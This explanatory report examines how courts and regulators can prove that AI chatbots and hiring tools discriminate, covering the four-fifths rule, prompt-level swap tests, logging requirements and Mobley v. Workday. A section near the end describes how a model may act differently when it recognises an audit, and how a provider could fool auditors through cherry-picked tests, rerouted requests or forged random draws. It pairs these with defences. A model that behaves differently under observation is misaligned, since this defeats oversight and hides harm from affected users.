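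Congress wrote the disparate impact theory into Title VII in 1991. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies have used since 1978, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact. If half of the men who apply are selected, for example, the rate for women should be at least 40 per cent. The calculation uses only totals, so it can't show which of the rejected women would have been selected if they had been men.

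In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether statistics about many cases could prove discrimination in one. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. After allowing for 39 other factors, it found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court rejected his claim by five votes to four, holding that he had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose and that he had offered no evidence specific to that case.

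Justice William Brennan calculated in his dissent that, in cases about as serious as McCleskey's, about 59 per cent of the defendants sentenced to death for killing white people would have avoided that sentence if their victims had been Black. Juries in those cases imposed the death penalty on 34 per cent of defendants whose victims were white and 14 per cent of those whose victims were Black, and $1 - 14/34 \approx 0.59$. On these figures, the victim's race more likely than not made the difference for a typical defendant like McCleskey.

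The U.S. Supreme Court majority did accept statistics in employment cases and in disputes over the selection of jury pools. It explained that those statistics concern fewer decision-makers and fewer relevant factors, whereas every trial jury is unique and must weigh innumerable features of the defendant and the crime. An employer can also be asked to explain a disparity, which the law doesn't normally expect of jurors.

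These reasons apply poorly to a chatbot, because one model answers every user, the auditor can keep every other feature of the prompt the same, and the operator can respond to the results. An average over thousands of prompts would still leave Ashley with McCleskey's problem, a lack of evidence from her own case. A prompt-level test gives her that evidence, but not evidence of purpose, which the US Constitution requires but British discrimination law does not.

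### Does "more likely than not" mean "twice as likely"?

A civil claimant usually has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. Under the bounds on the probability of necessity, the rates of cautious advice are enough on their own to show this only if the rate under Ashley's name is more than twice the rate under Anthony's. The rates are 55 per cent under her name and 40 per cent under his, so the probability that she received cautious advice because of her name could be anywhere from 27 to 100 per cent.

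Some American courts use the same threshold in injury cases. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a federal appeals court considered in 1995 whether Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused two children's birth defects. It held that statistical proof had to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The reasoning is that if a drug raises a risk from 1 to 3 in 1,000, two-thirds of the cases among users are additional, compared with only a third if it raises the risk from 2 to 3 in 1,000.

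The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object to the converse, that a smaller increase means the drug probably wasn't responsible. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people would fall ill without a drug. The drug protects five of them but makes ten other people ill, so 15 people on the drug fall ill. The risk has risen by only half, but the drug caused ten of the 15 illnesses. A drug can also bring forward illnesses that people would have had anyway, and a final count would miss this harm. A name could likewise turn some cautious replies bold and more bold replies cautious. A risk that more than doubles is therefore enough to show probable causation, provided the rates are right, but a court that requires such an increase will reject some valid claims.

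British judges have also limited the rule for mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, because scientists usually can't tell which exposure caused a given case. The courts accept a material increase in risk instead. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a woman had died of mesothelioma after exposure at work raised her risk by about 18 per cent, and the UK Supreme Court declined to require a doubling. A similar exception for chatbots would help users when the operator had not saved the random draws, but judges have kept the mesothelioma exception narrow.

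Other critics think that even a high probability may not justify a verdict if it comes only from statistics. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. A spectator chosen at random probably got in without paying, but few people would hold him liable on that evidence.

The objection is weaker against a prompt-level test, because the audit measures the process that produced Ashley's reply, whereas the rodeo figures describe only the crowd. The audit's result is more like evidence that a casino loaded its dice before a particular throw. A judge could still hesitate. If cautious advice were three times as likely under women's names, up to a third of the women who received it would also have received it as men, yet they could win their cases.

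The doubling rule and the four-fifths rule can also disagree, because the first compares rates of bad outcomes and the second compares rates of good ones. In the table, a hiring model selects at random among equally qualified applicants, and only the name affects their chances.

| Selected, woman's name | Selected, man's name | Ratio for the four-fifths rule | Lowest probability that the name caused a woman's rejection |
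|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99% | 0.98 | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.50 | 43% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.50 | 67% |

The first model easily passes the four-fifths rule, but any woman it rejects can show that her name was probably the reason. The second model fails the rule badly, but a woman it rejects may not be able to prove her case from the rates alone. A regulator who checked only the group ratio would overlook the first model and treat the other two as equally bad.

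### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive?

Ashley's range of 27 to 100 per cent doesn't settle her case, so the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. In Britain and the EU, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court could infer discrimination. The defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate. A clear 15-point difference on Ashley's own prompt would probably be enough for the first step. The operator would then have to rule out an effect on her reply, which it couldn't do from the probabilities alone. It might succeed if it had stored the random draws and could replay them. Ashley could lose with the same audit under an American statute that leaves the burden with the claimant.

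Ashley could also describe the harm as having worse odds. Suppose an employer awards a promotion by lottery and gives each man two tickets and each woman one. Every woman has a grievance, including those who would have lost with two tickets. A prompt-level test can measure the difference in odds without a coupling.

Courts have sometimes compensated people for losing a chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager ran a contest in which 50 finalists competed for 12 acting jobs, and one finalist missed the selection because he hadn't given her proper notice. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but the English Court of Appeal upheld the jury's award of £100. The *Bostock* test fits lost odds less naturally because it concerns a change in the outcome. Still, the lost-chance argument matches what a sampling model does to its users better than an attempt to work out the result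 of a single draw.

### What must companies measure or explain?

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and it must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

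$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate for the group}}{\text{selection rate for the most selected group}}$$

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to rerun anyone's application. A hiring tool with opposite biases that cancel out, like the chatbot in the example of engineers and teachers, could therefore get a perfect ratio of 1.

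California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, but they don't require employers to test. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. Either an individual audit or a group comparison could count. Employers must also keep data from their automated systems for four years, including data about individual applicants. This would help an auditor reconstruct a prompt if the same version of the model was still available.

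A 2024 Colorado statute would have required organisations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces this requirement with duties to notify and explain. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

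The new act covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. If such a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. On request, the person can learn the tool's name, its version number, and the categories and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied these details. The person can also correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, which the organisation must offer where commercially reasonable.

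A version number would help an auditor test the right model, and the data categories might reveal a cue that Latoya didn't know about. But the act doesn't entitle her to the full prompt, the random draws or an account of what would have happened if she were white. Organisations must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the act.

Ashley's complaint probably falls outside the act. The act excludes chatbots that give information or recommendations if nobody markets, configures or intends them for the covered decisions and their use policy forbids such use. For covered tools, only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify and explain. However, the Colorado General Assembly left existing discrimination law in place, and courts can divide liability between a tool's developer and the organisation using it according to their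 fault.

The EU's AI Act classes systems for hiring, promotion and checking people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it for career advice. Developers of high-risk systems must examine training data for possible bias and build in automatic logs, which both developers and users must normally keep for at least six months. A person harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements for such systems to December 2027 at the latest.

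An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions made without human involvement. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as poor. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

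This is close to an individual audit, except that the company can choose which data to vary. A bank could truthfully tell Latoya that another $10,000 in savings would probably have got her the full loan, without testing what would have happened under the name Emily. If it varied her name, she would need the probabilities before and after the change, not just one new result. The Court did not accept trade secrecy as an automatic excuse, so a company that relies on it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

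### What does the US retreat from disparate impact change?

While these rules were taking shape, the US government turned against disparate-impact liability, which is liability for unequal group outcomes. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money, and in January 2026 HUD proposed removing its disparate-impact rules on housing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed with the credit rule of April 2026, in force since 21 July. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau no longer uses disparate impact in supervising lenders and looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that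 a civil rights group has filed a second lawsuit against the rule.

The broadest attack on disparate-impact liability came on 9 June 2026 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the government. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to even them out, which the Constitution forbids. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The opinion concludes that group disparities should be used only to detect likely intentional discrimination.

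It would limit disparate-impact claims in three ways. An employer would need only a rational business reason for its practice. The claimant would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and identify an alternative that works equally well and has less disparate impact.

*Griggs* is an awkward precedent for the opinion because the Supreme Court imposed liability despite a finding that the company had not intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges this, but points out that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race. That account of the facts is plausible, but the Court wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation. Congress didn't mention intent when it later added disparate impact to the statute.

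The opinion doesn't change the statute. It binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC had already stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected to that decision and mentioned biased AI hiring tools. Employees can still bring disparate-impact claims unless the courts rule otherwise, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

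Many states disagree with the federal position. Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. NFHA (2026), an alliance of fair-housing groups, welcomed the guidance in September 2026.

If a federal agency no longer acts on unequal outcomes between groups, a test showing that a model changes its decision when only the name changes is among the strongest statistical evidence left. It still isn't direct evidence of intent, so an agency that insists on direct evidence, such as an incriminating email, may ignore it.

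If courts adopt the stricter conditions in the June opinion, swap tests can also help a private claimant meet them. A swap test keeps everything else in the application the same, so it can show that the model caused a difference, rather than the applicants' schooling or the employer's other practices. The auditor can then remove names from the input and check whether the model still picks equally capable people. If it does, the claimant has an alternative that costs the employer almost nothing.

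However, employers may become less willing to run these tests. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for them to decide whether to keep checking for unintentional bias. A company that hires nationwide may worry that federal officials will object if it adjusts a tool to even out group results, while a California court may hold a lack of testing against it. A swap test is less likely to draw the federal objection, because it aims to make the model treat the same application alike under every name, regardless of group totals.

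On balance, the retreat would hurt Latoya's case. Suppose a bank's own chatbot had given her the advice. Her name changed that advice by only 1 percentage point, while her area changed it by 16. Under the new federal credit rule, the 16-point effect would count only if the bank had deliberately used postcodes as a substitute for race, which Financial Services Perspectives says is still intentional discrimination. Without evidence that it did, her best individual evidence would be about her name, which hardly affected the advice.

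## Who can run such an audit, and what would make its result reliable evidence?

Ashley has a screenshot of one cautious reply. The company that runs the chatbot has, or once had, the full prompt, the model version and perhaps the random draws that produced the reply. An auditor's access to this material mainly determines what they can test. The company has the most access, but it would also be hurt most by a bad result.

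### What each party can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as documents, data and internal tests.

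| Who | Population-level test | Prompt-level test | Response-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with a screenshot | No | Very large effects only | No |
| Researcher with paid access | Yes | Approximate | Usually only bounds |
| Regulator with the provider's records | Yes | Yes, if the prompt and model version survive | Only if the provider saved the random state |
| Provider | Yes | Yes, if the prompt and model version survive | Only if it saved the random state |

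A screenshot alone doesn't support any of the three tests, but Ashley can do more if she acts before the company updates the model. She can ask her question repeatedly, then change the name in the chatbot's memory and ask again. In an evening she could collect about 16 replies under each name, enough to detect a very large effect, but detecting a gap like 55 against 40 per cent would take far more replies. If the chatbot draws on past chats, her repeated attempts could also affect later replies, and switching that feature off would change the prompt she wants to test.

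A researcher can collect far more replies at little cost. The 26,000 replies for a test with 20 edits would cost about $180 if each prompt had 2,000 tokens, each reply had 300, and the provider charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

The harder problem is reproducing the prompt that the public's chatbot receives. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system and makes repeated queries easy. It also holds that the results are bound to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the same system as the public. Researchers who pay for direct access usually reach the model without the instructions and memory that the company's own chatbot adds. Such details can matter a lot, as OpenAI's researchers found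 when they moved a name from a profile to memory.

Ashley can give the researcher her messages and a copy of her stored memories, but not the company's hidden instructions. If the chatbot uses an open model, the researcher can also infer random draws that fit her reply, under an assumed coupling. For a closed model, the researcher can usually only bound the probability that the name made the difference.

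A regulator with legal powers can demand the exact prompt from the provider, but it can't obtain records the provider never made, such as the random state used to generate a reply. The provider also lacks those records for past replies, though it can start saving the random state for future ones.

### What a replay needs

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Another version may give different probabilities |
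| Company's instructions, earlier messages and stored memory | Together with the user's question, they make up the prompt |
| Sampling settings | The temperature and any cut-off for unlikely tokens affect the odds |
| Random state and sampler code | They determine which token the draws select |
| Hardware and arithmetic routines | Rounding can decide a near tie |

The random state takes up little space. Some generators can compute every draw from a short key and the draw's position in the sequence, so 16 bytes per reply would be enough. For a billion replies a day, that comes to 16 gigabytes.

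The prompt is much more sensitive, because it may mention Ashley's health, finances or maternity leave. European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and users expect deleted chats to disappear. But an American worker usually has 180 or 300 days to file a Title VII charge, and a borrower has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the company deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence would often be gone before the user spoke to a lawyer.

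One compromise is to preserve the full record only when a user reports a reply. The company could encrypt the record with a key that only the user holds, and the user could make it unreadable by destroying the key. This would help Ashley, who was suspicious at once, but not Latoya if she never learned that the chatbot gave other people bolder advice. The company could also keep a random sample of conversations from users who agree, which would allow tests across many users but would probably not include Latoya's.

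### When identical requests give different results

Even a complete log may not reproduce a reply, because rounding depends on which other requests the server is processing. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect in small open models solving school maths problems. At tokens where the model's top two choices had similar scores, Matteson had the model continue from each choice, usually several times, and compared how often it reached the right answer to estimate how much that token mattered.

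Matteson then resubmitted the same batch of requests with the same random seeds. The two runs differed on 9 to 23 per cent of the estimates of whether a token helped, hurt or made no difference. These percentages exclude tokens for which no run found an effect.

Both runs continued from the internal state the model saved while writing. An auditor often has only the text and must feed it back into the model. When Matteson did this in a third run, 34 to 49 per cent of the estimates disagreed with the first run, which was 14 to 28 percentage points more than the disagreement between identical runs.

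Matteson deliberately chose close calls, so these figures don't show that rounding changes a tenth of all tokens. Each estimate also relied on at most 16 continuations per choice, so one changed answer could move it away from zero. In most disagreements, one estimate showed an effect and the other showed none, and outright reversals never exceeded 6.2 per cent. The errors also roughly cancelled out on average. Replaying a single reply is therefore not safe, but a prompt-level test is fairly safe because it averages over many replies.

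Batch-invariant routines can remedy this by doing the arithmetic in the same order whatever else the server is processing, though they make the server somewhat slower. When Matteson switched them on, all three runs gave identical results. Both the disagreement between identical requests and the extra error from feeding text back in fell to zero. Matteson tested only one model and 106 estimates, but the result is good evidence that rounding caused the disagreements.

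The replay is reliable only if the company was already using these routines when it answered Ashley. If it switches them on just for the audit, the replay will give the same result every time, but a near tie could still go differently than it did originally. The auditor should therefore replay her own prompt first. If the text doesn't match her screenshot, the replay under Anthony's name isn't reliable either.

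Without the routines, the auditor can replay both prompts many times in different batches, using the same stored draws. If Ashley's prompt produces cautious advice in 98 of 100 replays and Anthony's produces bold advice in 97, rounding is very unlikely to explain the difference.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit about automated hiring shows how hard it can be to get this kind of evidence. Workday sells recruitment software, including AI features that compare applicants with a job's requirements. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after companies using the software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs think this entry could have indicated his race.

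Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint. In July 2024 she rejected the claims of intentional discrimination in a revised version but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied partly on the number and timing of the rejections. Some came within an hour of an application and outside business hours, which made it plausible that software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. More than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

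The plaintiffs then asked for Workday's own bias tests, including the data, code and results, and for its customers' records of applicants. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. She did order Workday to hand over reports about its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she considered these reports relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring.

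Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that test data and computer code are facts. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the court followed a 2004 decision under which raw data isn't privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday stated that its lawyers had curated the test data for the purpose of legal advice and that it had never submitted the data to a regulator.

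The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. The court held that mentioning the tests wasn't enough. It also didn't accept their arguments that Workday had failed to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024 and had shown some test data to an outside auditor.

Favro notes in *AI Governance* that the court found the tests had some value as evidence, though they weren't the best evidence of disparate impact. The plaintiffs lost access to the tests because of who had designed them and why.

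The plaintiffs' request for applicants' records failed for a different reason. The court held that Workday didn't control the records, because its contracts restrict its use of customers' data and let customers oppose disclosure. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records.

Lin upheld the privilege ruling on 24 June, according to Houston Harbaugh. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she had allowed claims under California law to proceed two days earlier. She then refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age, according to a July report in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action, which could cover millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November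 and also asked her to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court hasn't decided whether the software discriminates.

In its latest arguments, Workday claims that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the available data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation, according to Bot Mutiny. In an earlier order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had no data on group membership for the records used to evaluate its models.

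Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. The plaintiffs cite figures of about 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, so most applications fail with or without the features, and a list of failures can't show whether the features changed the failure rate.

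A swap test could fill both gaps in the plaintiffs' evidence. The auditor would supply the cue, such as a graduation year that suggests the applicant's age, so they wouldn't need anyone's real age. Changing only that cue would also test causation directly. But the auditor would need to run the tools with each employer's settings. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them.

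### What privilege means for tests inside companies

Under the May ruling, a company that finds in its own tests that its model treats women worse can withhold the results from those women, provided its lawyers shape the tests for legal advice. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct bias testing. Their firm and Houston Harbaugh both defend employers, so many companies will probably get similar advice.

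The protection has limits. A magistrate judge's order doesn't bind other courts. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it uses favourable tests to defend itself in court, and that the privilege would probably be lost for material prepared for a regulator. Secrecy can also hurt a company. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers that an agency or plaintiff may be able to infer adverse impact from missing records. In California, a company that wants credit for its anti-bias testing will probably have to show what it found.

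The order also doesn't make the model's behaviour secret. A claimant could ask a court to let her own expert run new tests, since the federal rules allow requests to test things the other side controls. The court might limit the number of queries or forbid the expert to publish the company's instructions.

Legislators can avoid much of the dispute by requiring a particular test and making companies report the result, as New York City does for group selection rates. A company would struggle to claim that a test required by law was done only to get legal advice. It might still run a more thorough test in private, and Houston Harbaugh recommends keeping such private testing separate from the required testing.

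### How an audit can go wrong even when the statistics are right

A provider that chooses its own test cases can get a good result without falsifying anything. Suppose a model is biased and each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the provider runs four independent tests, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one will miss the bias, and the provider can publish only that one. It can also leave out kinds of request that have produced biased responses before.

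The auditor should choose the prompts, preferably at random from real conversations whose users have consented. If 5 per cent of those prompts produced biased replies, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditor should also fix the outcome and the analysis before seeing any replies. Casper and colleagues say that readers can't interpret an audit properly unless they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used.

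A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Audit prompts are often easy to spot because they come from templates and have no typing errors or earlier conversation. If the model then gives more careful advice under both names, the difference between its answers may shrink. A dishonest provider could also shrink the difference by sending the auditor's requests to a different model, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests.

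The auditor can send realistic prompts through ordinary accounts and compare the replies with those in the provider's logs. Suppose 55 per cent of the logged replies to 400 women were cautious, but only 41 per cent are when the auditor resends the same prompts. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests. The model may have detected the audit, or the provider may have changed the system since the original replies.

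Logs need protection too, because a company could cheat in a replay. It could use Ravfogel and colleagues' method to generate hundreds of sets of random noise that reproduce Ashley's cautious reply, then hand over one that also produces cautious advice for Anthony.

A sealed log lets an auditor detect changes to the company's records. When the chatbot replies, the company computes a hash of the record, a short string that would be different if the record were altered, and gives it to the user or an independent body. The record should include a secret random number so that nobody can guess a short prompt by hashing likely candidates. The auditor later recomputes the hash from the company's record and checks that it matches the original. A match proves that nobody has changed the record since the company sealed it, but not that the record was accurate when it was sealed.

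### A ladder of evidence

An auditor's result may be good enough to open an inquiry but not to decide a case. Each step in the table includes the evidence from the steps above it.

| Evidence | Open an inquiry? | Make the company explain? | Support a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screenshot | Rarely by itself | No | No |
| Repeated paired replies to the user's prompt | Yes | Sometimes | Only that the edit changed the odds |
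| Baseline edits and several names per group | Yes | Yes | Yes, about her odds; sometimes about her reply |
| Replay from a sealed log | Yes | Yes | Yes, about her reply |
| Population-level test as well | Yes | Yes | Yes, about her reply and the company's wider practice |

US federal courts hold expert evidence to a stricter standard than an agency needs to open an inquiry. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether others can test a method, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether it has a known error rate and standards for applying it, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. Judges use these criteria to decide whether to hear the evidence, and a claimant whose evidence is heard can still lose.

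A single screenshot is weak evidence by all of these criteria. Anthony would get cautious advice 40 per cent of the time, so a cautious reply is not unusual for a man, and anyone can edit an image. The screenshot still gives a regulator a date and a question, which is enough to ask the company to preserve the record. Many similar complaints would be a better reason for a full inquiry. Mobley's claims went ahead based on the pattern of his rejections, before any outside expert had tested the software.

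**Repeated paired replies** give the audit a known error rate, which the auditor sets through the significance threshold and the number of replies. Another expert can repeat the audit if the provider still offers the same model version. The statistical methods are standard, but they can't show whether the model reacted to gender or to something else about the name. The audit also needs an error rate for whoever labels the replies as cautious or bold.

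**Testing baseline paraphrases and several names** makes gender a much more convincing explanation for differences in advice. If all five women's names produced more cautious advice than all five men's, the company should have to explain why. British and EU courts could then shift the burden of proof to the company. An American agency could demand an explanation even where the claimant keeps that burden in court. Researchers have only recently begun to use paraphrase baselines for language models and have no agreed way of choosing them, so the auditor should publish every edit and expect the other side to test its own.

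This evidence could support a finding that Ashley had worse odds because of her gender. It usually can't show that this particular reply would have been different, but a court wouldn't need that reply replayed when the gap is as large as 52 per cent against 5 per cent.

**A replay from a sealed log** can answer the question about her reply, and an auditor can measure its error rate. If the auditor replays 1,000 logged conversations unchanged and 990 match the original word for word, the replay fails about 1 per cent of the time on unchanged prompts. This works only if the log contains the actual random state. If the auditor has to infer the noise under a coupling such as Gumbel-max, nobody can measure how often the answer is wrong, because nobody ever observes the reply the user would have received. Such a result would be much easier to challenge under *Daubert*.

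Even a perfect replay does not replace the earlier steps. If replaying a harmless paraphrase also turns Ashley's cautious advice into bold advice, the change under Anthony's name is, by itself, weak evidence about gender. If the replay gives Anthony the same cautious reply, the company has answered the claim about that reply, but Ashley's odds of getting bold advice may still have been worse than his.

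A population-level test shows a regulator whether to order a remedy for one user or for everyone, though an average effect near zero wouldn't refute Ashley's case. It also checks the replays. Reusing the original random draws doesn't alter the model's probabilities, so replays of a large random sample of conversations under another name should give cautious advice about as often as fresh runs under that name. If the replays give cautious advice 54 per cent of the time and the fresh runs 40 per cent, the auditor should suspect that the logs are inaccurate.
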